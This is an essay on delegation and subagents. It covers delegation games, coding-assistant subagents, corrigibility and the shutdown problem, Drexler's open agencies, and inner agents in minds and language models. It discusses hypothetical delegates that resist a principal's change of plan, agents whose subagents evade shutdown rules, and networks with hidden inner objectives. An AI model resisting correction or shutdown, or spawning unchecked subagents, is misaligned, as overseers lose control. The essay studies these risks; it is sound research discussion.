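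Neither a principal nor its delegate has to be a group. Cole could hire Dunn to trace a lost cousin, or use a kitchen timer, which is a delegate of sorts but hardly an agent. When the principal is a group agent, the delegate may be outside the group. If Dunn falls ill and the firm hires someone else, the firm still has the same three partners and the same rule for turning their votes into decisions. Dunn can also work for several firms in the same month without making them one group.

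### Coffee, then tea

In the coffee example from *Managed vs Unmanaged Agency*, a process that wants caffeine sends a second process to get coffee. The second process should stop if its parent settles for tea, but it was told only to get coffee, and nothing in that goal implies that tea will do. It considers possible futures and picks actions that lead to coffee, so it treats the parent's change of plan as an obstacle, like a broken coffee machine. An instruction to get caffeine would have helped here, but the same problem would return if the parent decided to take a nap instead.

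The essay compares two remedies, management and trust. With management, the parent restricts what the second process can do or even consider, requires reports on its reasoning, and can alter it or shut it down. The process also expects to lose influence if it works against the parent. With trust, the parent selects a process that itself values honesty, openness and accepting correction, and then leaves it free. Such a process would drop the coffee because it prefers not to interfere with the parent's plans.

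According to the essay, managing a process limits it more than it seems to. The parent has to block many harmless actions to keep the process away from a few bad ones. The process then fails at small steps so often that it can't build longer plans on them. For example, if the partners forbid Dunn to speak to anyone connected with the case, he can't talk to the court clerk who could have told him where to look.

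According to the essay, trust avoids this loss, though ideally the trust should not be naive. The principal first has to find a delegate with the right values and learn enough about it to be confident. A mistake may also be more harmful, because fewer controls limit the damage. The partners might reasonably give Dunn several small jobs before a large one.

These claims are conjectures. The essay reports observing that closely managed subagents are weaker, but gives no measurements. It relies on the same observation to predict that loosely managed AI systems will tend to outmanoeuvre closely managed ones, which would push developers towards less control.

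One commenter objected that management can be good for the managed, citing Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative and positive liberty (roughly, freedom from interference and the capacity to direct one's own life). For example, someone forced to eat well may have more energy for everything else. plex agreed if the restriction suits what the person wants, but thought that constant resentment of it would usually outweigh the benefit. The first commenter also pointed out that agents can organise themselves through markets, democracies and networks. Another commenter thought that "managed" wrongly suggests active control, because many useful processes do their jobs only because something selected them to.

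Others denied that the human mind starts a separate process to get coffee. They argued that a person has one planning system, whose goal changes from coffee to tea. If they are right, the example describes the brain poorly but could still describe software. A participant who defended the essay's picture of the mind conceded that it matters more for distant delegates, and asked how it would apply to an agent spread between Earth and Pluto. A radio signal takes more than four hours to travel that far. An order to stop would often arrive too late, so the principal would have to rely mostly on having chosen the right delegate.

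### Faithful delegates with a bad joint result

Even a perfectly trustworthy delegate may have to deal with delegates who serve other people. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, model this situation mathematically. A delegation game pairs each principal with one delegate, and only the delegates choose actions. Each principal and each delegate has their own utility for every outcome, and a delegate's utility may differ from its principal's.

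In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn, worth 6, and a beachfront road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion costs each of them 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. Call the passengers Alice and Bob, and suppose that they value the outcomes exactly as their cars do. Alice's utility comes first:

| | Bob's car takes the autobahn | Bob's car takes the beachfront |
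|---|---|---|
| Alice's car takes the autobahn | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| Alice's car takes the beachfront | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Alice is better off if her car takes the autobahn, whatever Bob's car does, and the same is true for Bob. Both cars therefore take the autobahn every day, and each passenger gets 3. If the cars tossed a coin each morning to decide which one took the beachfront, each passenger would get 4 on average.

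Sourbut and colleagues use four measures to separate the things that can go wrong, each running from 0 to 1:

| Measure | What it compares | Score when both cars take the autobahn |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | A delegate's preferences with its principal's | 1 |
| Individual capability | A delegate's choice with its best response | 1 |
| Collective alignment | The delegates' preferences with one another | About 0.35 |
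| Collective capabilities | The delegates' joint result with the best they could achieve | 0 |

To calculate individual alignment, we shift and rescale both utility functions so that their units don't matter. We then measure the distance between them, halve it, and subtract that from 1. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0. If Alice actually valued the beachfront at 6 and the autobahn at 2, with the same congestion costs, her car's score would fall to about 0.16.

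Individual capability is the share of the available gain that a delegate gets, given what the others do. With Bob's car on the autobahn, Alice's car can get 3 or 2, depending on its road. If it chose its road at random, it would get 2.5 on average, so its individual capability would be 0.5.

Collective alignment compares each delegate with an imaginary one that wants to maximize everyone's total utility. It is 1 only if all the delegates have the same preferences. For individually perfect delegates, collective capabilities are 0 if the delegates do no better than their worst equilibrium and 1 if they reach the highest possible average. The two cars' only equilibrium gives an average of 3, and the highest possible average is 4. If the cars tossed a coin, they would average 4 and score 1.

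The loss can be much greater than in this example. Sourbut and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma to prove that perfectly aligned and individually capable delegates can lose almost everything that was at stake. Suppose two farmers share an underground lake, and each has a machine that decides how much to pump. If both machines pump moderately, each farmer makes 99. If only one pumps heavily, its owner makes 100 and the other farmer makes nothing. If both pump heavily, each farmer makes 1. Pumping heavily always earns a machine's owner 1 more, whatever the other machine does, so two machines that each serve their owner's interests will both pump heavily and each farmer will make 1 instead of 99.

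Giving the delegates nearly identical preferences may not help much. The proof uses the Traveller's Dilemma. In a common version, two delegates each name a whole number from 2 to 100, and both receive the lower number. If the numbers differ, the delegate who named the lower one gains an extra 2 and the other loses 2. Their payoffs never differ by more than 4, so they broadly agree about which outcomes are good. But if one names 100, the other does best by naming 99, to which the best response is 98, and so on until both name 2, which is the only equilibrium.

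Better cooperation between the delegates doesn't fully solve the principals' problem either. If the delegates are perfectly capable, individually and collectively, and each is perfectly aligned with its principal, they will reach a result that can't be improved for one principal without making another worse off. But that result may not give the principals the highest total utility, because the delegates may measure utility on different scales. If Alice's car doubled all its utility numbers, cars that maximised their combined total would give her the autobahn every day.

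Sourbut and colleagues also generated random games, mostly small, and varied each measure while holding the others fixed. The principals did better on average as each measure rose. In the smallest games, alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordination is easy when there are few outcomes. The researchers could estimate alignment from limited observations far more accurately than capability. To judge how well two delegates cooperate, we need to see what they achieve both alone and together. The model leaves out principals who act for themselves or share a delegate, so it can't represent three partners who instruct Dunn jointly.

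Delegates that cooperate well may start to resemble a group agent, as the cars do. On a morning when Alice loses the toss, her car takes the beachfront and gets her 2, although it could get her 3 by joining Bob's car on the autobahn. To predict its choice, we need to know what maximises the total for both passengers, not just what Alice wants.

### What software developers call a subagent

Programmers now use "subagent" mostly for a kind of delegate. Willison explains in *Subagents* that this delegation is useful because a language model can hold only a limited amount of text in its working memory, or context. The limit is usually at most about a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and results are often better below 200,000. A programming assistant can save space by starting a fresh copy of itself with an empty context and a written assignment. The copy does the work and returns a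 result, so the assistant never has to read everything the copy read.

Willison asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to change a page on his blog that shows how a text has been revised. He wanted a darker colour to mark the individual characters that had changed. The assistant first asked an "Explore" subagent to find all the code that produced the page, and suggested folders and keywords to search. A few seconds later, the subagent returned a summary with the file names and line numbers the assistant needed to start editing.

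Some assistants run several subagents at once, sometimes using faster and cheaper models. Others give them special roles, such as reviewing code or running tests. *Building an internal agent*, a developer's account of adding subagents to a company's own system, describes subagents that each have their own prompt and either a list of permitted tools or all of their parent's tools. The developer doubted that giving subagents less access would meaningfully improve security.

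The four questions used to compare Bell, Dunn and Cole's caution have clear answers for these subagents. Their goals for the job come from the parent's prompt, and their general habits come from training, which they may share with the parent. Their tools determine how they can act on the world, so one may only be able to read files while another can edit them. The underlying model would exist without the parent, but the particular run would not. If the parent changes its mind, the run has no further purpose. This can't happen midway in the simplest arrangement, because the parent waits for the result. It can happen when several subagents run at once, and something then has to tell them to stop.

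These subagents are therefore delegates, even when they are exact copies of the parent, and the parent manages them fairly closely. Willison's example also shows a small drawback of telling a delegate so little. The assistant's instructions didn't mention the darker colour, so the subagent could find the code but couldn't suggest an easier way to do what Willison wanted.

### Does a rule about the agent cover what it builds?

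Suppose the law firm promises a client that it will destroy her medical records when the case ends. The promise presumably covers the copies Dunn has at home. It may also cover an expert's report that quotes from the records. It doesn't require the expert to forget what she learned about brakes from the case. The promise mentions only "the firm", so we have to work out from its purpose who and what else it covers.

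Rules for AI systems raise the same question, and there is less custom to settle it. When someone shuts down a programming assistant, most people would expect the subagents it is running to stop too, but not a website it built last month to disappear. The assistant may also have written a program that checks the site every night and repairs whatever is broken. A rule requiring "the agent" to be shut down would not cover the repair program if the term means only the assistant, and would also take down the website if it means everything the assistant has made.

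In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents have default incentives to resist one. They looked for a utility function that would make an agent shut down safely when someone pressed a button, without giving it any incentive to cause or prevent the pressing. They also wanted this behaviour to carry over to any subsystems the agent created and to modified versions of itself. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

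The problem remains largely open. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports little progress since then on defining goals that are both useful and corrigible. It gives three reasons why developers might need to change a system's goals: they specified the goals wrongly, the system generalised wrongly from its training, or the developers' preferences changed. Nayebi (2026) still starts by restating the five requirements in the 2015 paper, the first of which is to shut down when asked.

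A requirement about new subsystems is only as clear as our definition of a subsystem. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, says in *The subagent problem is really hard* that a subagent is almost impossible to define. He asks whether a corporation would count, or an employee, or a thousand pieces of code that sit on different computers and occasionally communicate. His best attempt defines subagents as reactive intelligences that can plan, but he doesn't think this definition is secure.

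In *Tackling the subagent problem*, Armstrong's methods for controlling subagents fall into four groups, which rule out the subagents' existence, their creation, their influence or their independence from the original agent. If we can limit an agent's total influence on the world, including its influence through anything it makes, we don't first need to decide which of its creations are subagents. But we do need a definition of influence that matches our informal idea of it, and Armstrong worries that this definition could have gaps too.

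He also considers identifying subagents by the information they process. Suppose an agent wants a paperclip that lies behind one of a hundred doors, and opening any door permanently locks the rest. The agent is about to go to sleep, and a few seconds later a voice will announce the right door. The agent can program a robot either to open a door at random, which succeeds 1 per cent of the time, or to listen to the announcement first, which always succeeds. A robot that listens processes information on the agent's behalf, as its higher success rate shows. We could then place other robots on a scale, from one that follows a fixed plan to one that the agent controls completely.

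Armstrong expects this to fail without some further idea. One difficulty is that the scale measures how sophisticated a creation is, but not whether a given rule should apply to it. The website's search function may process more information than the nightly repair program, yet the repair program seems much closer to what a shutdown rule is meant to cover. Whoever writes such a rule would probably do better to specify which creations must stop, which may continue, and who takes charge of those that remain.

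### When a delegate becomes a constituent

A delegate can also grow beyond the job it was given. A government might set up an agency to build river embankments. At first the minister decides where to build, sets the budget every year and can close the agency at will. The agency is still a delegate, and it stops work on any embankment the minister cancels.

Over thirty years, the agency's engineers come to know more about the rivers than anyone else. They have posts for life and take pride in their embankments, and whole towns depend on them. Parliament gives the agency its own tax on riverside property and, later, a seat on the planning council, where any major change to flood policy needs its consent. Then a new minister proposes to let some farmland flood so that the towns downstream will be safer. Suppose these are the utilities of the minister and the agency:

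| Policy | Minister | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Keep building embankments (the present policy) | 6 | 8 |
| Let the farmland flood | 10 | 2 |
| Let the farmland flood and have the agency run the new wetland | 8 | 9 |

In the early years, the government would have let the farmland flood, as the minister wished. Now the agency blocks that proposal, and the two sides agree on the third policy. Someone who predicted the government's decision from the minister's goals alone would be wrong.

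The answers to the four questions have changed as well. The agency's goals now come partly from its staff and the towns it protects. It could continue for some time without the minister's money. When the minister changes policy, the agency keeps its opinion and argues for it, as Bell does when her partners outvote her.

The agency became a constituent when its consent became part of how the government decides. Parliament may even have intended this, since engineers who can say no are a useful check on ministers who know little about rivers. Resistance alone would not have made the agency a constituent. If it had no say in policy and quietly kept building after the minister told it to stop, it would just be a bad delegate. The agency still acts as a delegate when it repairs a pump on the minister's orders.

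### Open agencies

An AI system that people rely on for many important jobs could gain bargaining power in a similar way. Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* proposes dividing such work so that no single system both makes the plans and carries them out. One set of models produces several plans in response to a request. Other models criticise and compare the plans, and people use these assessments to choose one. Separate systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline, while others monitor the results.

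Drexler contrasts an open agency with a single agent that keeps its goals and plans to itself and may defend them against change. In an open agency, goals are requests that people can rewrite, and plans have to be clear enough for other systems to follow. He thinks open agencies suit long projects that need many skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug. A single agent is often fine for driving a car or playing a board game. The parts of an open agency are roles, so one very capable model could in principle fill several.

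A commenter objected that a system can have properties that none of its parts has. Even if every component is aligned and ethical, the whole may drift towards something nobody wants, as corporations staffed by good people sometimes do. The commenter added that corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies have many parts, yet their goals can be very hard to change. On this view, we would have to examine a particular design before concluding that its goals are easy to change.

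Another commenter worried about the pressure on each part to get a larger budget. Someone replied by suggesting that ten or twenty models be run on the same question, so that a deceptive answer would stand out and people would stop using the model that gave it. This is a good way to catch a dishonest part, but the critic had already assumed that the parts were mostly honest, and the flood agency didn't need to lie to become powerful.

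Choosing among plans also gives people only limited control. One commenter calculated that picking the best of four billion plans conveys only 32 bits (four bytes) of information about what people want, while a detailed plan contains thousands of bytes. Nearly everything in the plan therefore comes from the model that wrote it. The commenter suggested having people comment on successive drafts instead, which would convey much more.

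Separate parts may also work less well together. A commenter on *Decomposing Agency*, an essay on dividing an agent's functions among different systems, argues that an advanced agent's goals affect what it tries to find out, and that both depend on what it can do. We should therefore expect interchangeable parts to perform worse than parts that developed together, as experience with bureaucracies suggests, though it is hard to say how much worse. A co-author of the essay later wrote that it asked far more questions than it answered, and that good answers were still lacking.

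Bureaucracies may have lessons for the design too. A commenter on Drexler recommended the sociologist Max Weber's account of them, in which trained officials have fixed duties, follow general rules and keep written records. Weber's officials also hold their posts for life, and lifetime tenure helped make the flood agency so hard to overrule. Drexler's systems would have limited time for each task, so they would have less opportunity to become entrenched. That advantage would shrink if people kept the same systems running for years because of their experience with the work.

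Drexler based the proposal on language models that respond to a request and then stop. Developers now routinely run such models in loops as agents, so an open agency would have to deliberately keep its roles separate. Its client could test this separation by changing the request. If a city asks for a tunnel and then decides on a bridge, the planners, critics and builders should all switch to the bridge. If the critics instead reject every bridge design and keep recommending the tunnel, the agency may have begun to defend a goal its client has dropped.

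## Trains of thought and personas within one mind

A delegate that defends a goal its client has dropped is easy to identify, but it is harder to tell whether a conflict within one person involves a second agent. Suppose Cole decides on Monday morning to be asleep by midnight, then starts a film at midnight. She may contain a second agent that wanted the film all along, or she may be a single agent whose preferences change during the day.

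A drive or a line of thought is an agent only if ascribing goals and beliefs to it, as well as to the whole person, improves our predictions. If it finds another way to reach its goal when the usual way is blocked, that would be a good sign. Veto committees and logarithmic pooling don't help us decide which parts are agents, because we can use them to describe almost any agent as a group of parts.

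### The case for inner agents

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind consists of many small processes, which he called agents. In his main example, a child is playing with blocks. A process called Builder makes a tower with the help of simpler ones that find a block, grasp it and put it in place. Another process, Wrecker, knocks towers down. If Builder and Wrecker conflict for too long, this weakens the process responsible for playing with blocks, and hunger or sleepiness may take over.

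Minsky wanted to explain intelligence in terms of parts that aren't intelligent, so he insisted that each of his agents does something too simple to need a mind. For example, the process that grasps a block to build a tower can't look for another way to build it. Most of his agents are therefore not agents in the sense of having goals and beliefs.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie proposed more capable inner agents. In *Picoeconomics* (1992) and *Breakdown of Will* (2001), he argues that a person is a succession of selves who bargain with one another, because people discount future rewards hyperbolically. A reward of size A that is D days away has a present value of about A/(1 + kD), where k measures impatience.

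Suppose Cole's k is 1, the film is worth 60 to her when she watches it, and a rested day, which comes one day later, is worth 100.

| When Cole compares them | Film | Rested day | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days before | 60/4 = 15 | 100/5 = 20 | Rested day |
| One day before | 60/2 = 30 | 100/3 = 33 | Rested day |
| At midnight | 60/1 = 60 | 100/2 = 50 | Film |

Her preference reverses at noon on Monday, half a day before the film. If she discounted exponentially, so that every day of delay halved a reward's value, the film would lead by 60 to 50 at midnight and by 30 to 25 the day before. She would plan to watch it and then do so. But Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein found in 1995 that 34 of 36 people switched from preferring a larger, later reward to preferring a smaller, earlier one as both came nearer.

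The Cole of Monday morning can't punish the Cole of midnight, but the Cole of midnight cares about what she will do on later nights. If she gives in now, she'll expect to give in again. So she may treat tonight as a precedent and compare a whole series of films with a whole series of rested days. Over four nights, the films are worth 60 + 30 + 20 + 15 = 125 to her at midnight, and the rested days 50 + 33 + 25 + 20 = 128, so she goes to bed. Over only three nights, the films are worth more, 110 to 108. Ainslie explains willpower as this kind of bargain, and it's fragile because Cole can always decide that tonight is an exception.

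Ainslie's selves meet the test for agency fairly well. Each has definite preferences and can plan, even against the others, as when Cole's morning self lends her laptop to a neighbour. But only one self exists at a time, and they all plan with the same brain. The arithmetic works without assuming that there are two agents in Cole's head at midnight.

Kaj Sotala's *Multiagent Models of Mind*, the essay series plex consulted for the meaning of "subagent", describes parts that are active at the same time. It draws on Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy in which clients treat a recurring feeling as a part of themselves with a protective purpose. To make the idea less mysterious, Sotala imagines a robot that remembers past disasters. Some of its processes steer it away from anything resembling those disasters, and others act quickly to stop the distress if a memory surfaces anyway.

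A man whose classmates humiliated him might joke whenever a conversation turns serious, turn down invitations to speak, and drink if he has to accept one. "Part of him is guarding against humiliation" is a short description that covers all three habits and would help us guess a fourth, which is some evidence for an inner agent. Success in therapy is weaker evidence, because talking to a feeling as if it were a person may help even if it isn't one. Surprising answers from the feeling are also weak evidence, since novelists get them from their characters.

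### One planner with changing goals

Some commenters on *Managed vs Unmanaged Agency* think this picture has too many agents and argue for a single planning system. One describes the planner as having a slot that different goals occupy in turn. Goals outside the slot can count against the current plan if it would be very bad for them, but they don't produce plans of their own.

Another commenter, who had worked in computational cognitive neuroscience for a couple of decades, agreed. On this view, goals compete in parallel all the time, and the competition can draw on rich associations. Strategic thinking, however, needs the whole system working together, and the brain can do only one piece of it at a time. One goal can therefore scheme against another only by getting the person to do the scheming. The commenter acknowledged that all the evidence is indirect.

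The argument relies on global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars put forward in the 1980s. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that work in parallel and unconsciously, for instance to recognise faces or control a hand. They share a workspace that can hold very little at once. When one process gets its content into the workspace, all the others can use it, and this availability is what makes the content conscious. Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and others later developed a version in which the workspace is a network of long-range connections between higher brain areas.

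Experiments support both halves of the theory. In 1998, Dehaene and colleagues asked people whether a number was larger or smaller than 5. Just before it, they flashed another number too briefly for anyone to notice. People still answered faster if the unseen number was on the same side of 5, so their brains had compared it with 5 without their being aware of it. But when people have to respond to two signals in quick succession, the second response is delayed, and the delay is longer the closer together the signals are, which suggests that some central stage handles one choice at a time.

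The steps of a new plan usually need different skills. To get revenge on a colleague, someone might have to recall what the colleague fears, imagine his reaction and choose her words. If those processes can share results only through the workspace, a second plan would have to wait until the workspace had room for it.

Ross Otto and colleagues tested something close to this in a study published in 2013. People chose between two options, each of which usually led to its own set of prizes but sometimes led to the other's. When an option unexpectedly led to the other's set and the person won a prize, someone who understood the layout should have switched options, since the other option led to that set more often, while someone who merely repeated rewarded choices would have stuck with the first. People showed signs of both planning and habit, but when they also had to keep some numbers in mind,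 the signs of planning largely disappeared and the habit remained.

Global workspace theory has had mixed results as a theory of consciousness. In 2025, a large collaboration that included its supporters and their rivals reported tests on 256 people, which generally failed to show the burst of brain activity that the theory predicted when an image disappeared from view. But the case against inner agents doesn't depend on the theory being right about consciousness, because it requires only that complicated planning passes through a shared system of limited capacity.

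Sotala's account also includes the workspace, where subagents compete to be heard. A commenter on plex's essay took the same view, writing that there is "a throne of current goal orientation" but that subagents bid for it with the help of a huge amount of unconscious processing. The two sides largely agree about the architecture but disagree about how clever the subagents are. A sceptic guessed that drives do perhaps a thousandth as much modelling and planning as the workspace, but admitted some inconsistency, having been willing to call bacteria agents.

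### Self-deception and the night-time vote

One reply is that people deceive themselves. They often seek status or protect their self-image while barely aware of doing so, and the person who raised this point called such behaviour a paradigm example of subgoals scheming against each other. It is hard to see how Cole could use her only planner to hide something from herself.

The neuroscientist answered with an example about writing comments online. Suppose someone has learned to link forceful comments with unpleasant replies and clever comments with praise. As he drafts a comment, his predicted reward rises and falls. When it falls, he feels like closing the website because that has worked before, and when it rises, he keeps polishing the sentence. Neither goal has a plan, even though one seems from outside to be outwitting the other.

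*Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar explanation for wishful beliefs. If someone goes to a place full of lions and one mauls her, her brain should become less likely to make such plans. But if the same kind of learning applied to perception, the unpleasantness of seeing a lion would teach her not to see lions. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* applies the idea to many tiny decisions, including what to attend to, but it also gives some weight to other causes, such as a tendency to assume that one's beliefs already fit together.

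These explanations account for much apparent self-deception, but the sequential view also allows for real self-deception. In another example from the comments, someone trying to save money felt tempted to buy a pizza very quickly, before noticing that it would cost anything. This is a strategy against oneself, but it doesn't require a second planner, because the person's only planner was briefly working to satisfy the desire for pizza.

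The other reply is that a lot of coherent, purposeful work goes on in the background. The commenter described lying awake with several "voters". Some voted for sleep because the body was tired, some voted for it because tomorrow needed to go well, and others voted against it because sleep would bring tomorrow closer. A sceptic said this fits a single planner that receives votes from short-sighted and far-sighted drives, and the first commenter partly agreed that the mind mixes votes about what is good.

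Both views allow for conflict, so we can't decide between them by how divided people feel. It would be more useful to see what happens when a drive's usual tactics fail. For example, a man who unconsciously avoids his doctor might always "forget" appointments until his wife starts driving him to them. If he then begins to pick quarrels with her on the mornings of appointments, simple associations would be hard to use as an explanation, because he has never avoided a doctor that way before. If the new tactic took several steps, none of which he had ever consciously considered, his behaviour would be good evidence for a planner in the background. We could also give him a demanding task to occupy his mind. If he has a separate planner, he should keep inventing tactics, whereas on the sequential view only his old habits should continue. Otto's result favours the sequential view, but only for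 a laboratory game in which nobody had anything to hide.

### Patients with divided brains

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. In daily life, the patients act much as they did before. From the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others tested them by flashing pictures to one side of the point they were looking at. Each half of the brain receives the opposite side of the view, and the left half controls speech in most people. When a picture appeared on the left, patients typically said they had seen nothing, yet their left hand could pick out the object it showed.

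In one test, the left half of a patient's brain saw a chicken's claw and the right half saw a snowy scene. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When the experimenters asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Apparently the speaking half hadn't seen the snow, so it made up a reason for the shovel.

In a 1971 paper, the philosopher Thomas Nagel asked how many minds such a patient has, and found something wrong with each answer.

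| Proposal | Nagel's objection |
|---|---|
| One mind, in the left half, with an automaton in the right | The right half's responses take too much attention and intelligence |
| One mind, in the left half, with stray experiences in the right | Those experiences are too well organised to be strays |
| Two minds | Outside the laboratory, the patient behaves like one person |
| One mind spread over both halves | It would be aware of both pictures and unable to compare them |
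| One mind usually, and two during experiments | Nothing happens inside the brain to create a second mind |

Nagel concluded that split-brain patients can't be said to have any whole number of minds. He also suspected that our ordinary idea of a single mind might not apply even to people with intact brains.

Counting agents may be easier than counting minds. During the chicken test, we can better predict what the patient's two hands will do by ascribing different beliefs to the two halves, but when he cooks dinner, one set of beliefs is enough. Nagel's last objection is then much weaker, because whether two systems act as one can depend on their surroundings. If a law firm's three partners lose all contact for an afternoon, they may act as three agents until they can talk again.

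Experiments on what the two halves of a divided brain can do at the same time have given mixed results. In 1989, Steven Luck and colleagues asked patients to search for a target among distracting shapes. The patients searched about twice as fast when the shapes were spread over both sides of their view as when they were all on one side. People with intact brains searched no faster, so each half of a divided brain seems to direct its own search. But in 1994, Harold Pashler and colleagues had four patients make two quick choices, one with each half of the brain and the hand it controls. The second response was delayed, just as it is in other people, so the halves still had to take turns choosing.

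Yair Pinto and colleagues disputed the classic findings more directly in 2017. They showed two patients shapes across the visual field and had them respond in speech, with the left hand or with the right. If each half of the brain were a separate observer, a patient should do well in speech only for shapes on the right, and with the left hand mainly for shapes on the left. Instead, whichever way they responded, both patients knew whether a shape had appeared and did far better than chance at identifying it and its location. This was also true when they were confident of their answers. Yet they couldn't compare a shape on one side with a shape on the other. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious observer.

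Gazzaniga and others replied that one half of the brain can cue the other, for example by a slight movement of the head or eyes that the other half notices. One such signal can convey whether a shape appeared, but picking out one of 16 places takes four yes-or-no signals. The better a patient does with places and shapes, the harder it is to explain everything by cues. The right half can also control the right side of the body, though more crudely than the left. The results come from only two patients, whose brains had years to adapt after surgery, but they still make it risky to cite split brains as clear proof that one skull can hold two agents.

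### Voices and searches in language models

Claims about inner agents in language models often conflate three things. The simplest is a prompted scheme, in which a developer tells a model to write as an optimist, then a sceptic, then a judge. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) distinguishes designs that show the user several personas from designs that run several agents in the background. It discusses a study in which one agent that cycled through the personas did worse than separate agents, apparently because the differences in output came from real exchange rather than from the persona labels.

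Copies of a model don't always reach better answers by reading each other's reasoning. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), five copies answered 4,900 exam questions and disagreed on 1,040. Each copy then reconsidered those questions, either alone or after reading the others' reasoning. The accuracy of the majority answer rose from 76.22 to 77.35 per cent in both cases, but reading the others' reasoning used 57 per cent more text.

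Several voices may also appear in one reasoning trace (the text a reasoning model writes before it answers), even when nobody assigned roles. For example, a model may write that something can't be right, consider another approach, and then return to the first.

A network could run an inner search with its own objective without expressing it in words. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues warned that training a network for one objective might produce a network that searches through possible actions and ranks them by a different objective. Detecting such a search would mean examining the network's internal activity, as Erik Jenner and colleagues did in 2024 with Leela, a strong chess program. In positions with a clear best line of play, they could decode the best move two turns ahead from this activity with 92 per cent accuracy, before the program had made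 its first move. Leela therefore seems to look ahead, but as far as anyone knows it does so to win, as its trainers intended, so this is not evidence of a second agent inside it.

### Societies of thought

The best-known evidence for several voices comes from Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models. They then used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to search the traces for signs of conversation. The reasoning models showed many more of these signs than their ordinary counterparts, even after controlling for trace length. The table gives the percentage-point difference in the share of traces with each behaviour.

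| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1, compared with DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B, compared with Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking and answering questions | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Shifting to another perspective | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Reconciling different views | +19.1 | +34.4 |

Gemini also estimated how many people seemed to be talking. When DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite a sentence about flinging hatred into a fire, Gemini found seven perspectives, including one that proposed new wordings and one that objected to any change of meaning. To check these judgments, Kim and colleagues gave Gemini 1,196 human debates without the speakers' names. It attributed 82 per cent of the words to the right speaker when there were two speakers, and 69 per cent when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, and we still need to know how many Gemini would find in the notes of one person arguing with herself.

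Kim and colleagues then tried to make a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 more conversational. They found a pattern in its internal activity that often goes with an "Oh!" of surprise in dialogue. They tested the model on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, it can reach 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The model's accuracy on 1,024 problems was 27.1 per cent without intervention, 54.8 per cent when the researchers strengthened the pattern, and 23.8 per cent when they reversed it.

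The effect is large, but conversation may not be the cause. With the pattern strengthened, the model also checked its results against the target about six more times per problem, which helps in Countdown. And strengthening a randomly chosen conversational pattern raised accuracy only about 4 points more than strengthening a random pattern of another kind. So most of the gain seems to come from something specific to the "Oh!", perhaps a tendency to notice that an attempt has failed.

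In the final experiments, they trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown and rewarded only correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 58 per cent in 250 steps, and its traces became more like conversations, although this was not rewarded. By step 120, Gemini found two personas that referred to themselves as "we" in the traces. Shifts of perspective became less common after about step 160, as the model learned to reach answers with fewer of them. We would expect this if the personas are a technique the model uses when it needs to, rather than lasting members of a group, like partners in a law firm.

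Some models first learned from written dialogues and others from monologues, with the same problems and correct answers. After 40 steps of further training, the Qwen model that had learned from dialogues reached about 38 per cent accuracy, and the one that had learned from monologues reached 28. For Llama models of similar size, the scores after 150 steps were 40 and 18 per cent. The sample monologue that Kim and colleagues print goes straight to the solution. It would be fairer to compare the dialogues with monologues that have as many doubts, checks and false starts. A Qwen model that had learned from neither also caught up eventually.

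Kim and colleagues decline to say whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. The second description seems to fit the evidence better. In the rewriting task, one network writes both the objector and the persona it objects to, and reads the whole trace as it does so, so the two appear to have no separate memories. No one has shown that the objector, like Bell, would keep its view after losing the argument.

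Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, looked for signs of eight personas, such as a planner, an explorer and a verifier, in the internal activity of four open models. To find the planner, they told a model to respond like a strategic planner, then told it not to plan, and compared its activity in the two cases. The difference gives a direction, which let them measure how far the activity pointed that way at each step of a trace.

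The personas were hard to tell apart. The eight directions varied in only about two to four independent ways, depending on the model. In two of the four models, Herrmann and colleagues could guess a paragraph's persona more accurately from how common each persona was than from the internal activity. The activity helped predict whether the answer would be right, but random directions did about as well. When they strengthened or weakened particular personas in particular paragraphs, three models improved by between 1 and 4 points, and the fourth fell from 53.0 to 38.5 per cent. They say they don't take their measurements to imply separate agents or voices.

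A trace also may not accurately describe the reasoning behind an answer. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) contrasts two explanations of why traces help, that their content is useful or that each extra word gives the model more time to compute. Valmeekam (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, reports that models trained on traces unrelated to the problem did about as well as models trained on correct ones, and warns against treating traces as human thoughts. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found a limit to this in school mathematics, where a model trained on swapped traces fell far behind as problems required more operations. Content therefore probably matters for hard problems, but a trace that reads like an argument between two people is still poor evidence that two separate agents or parts produced it.

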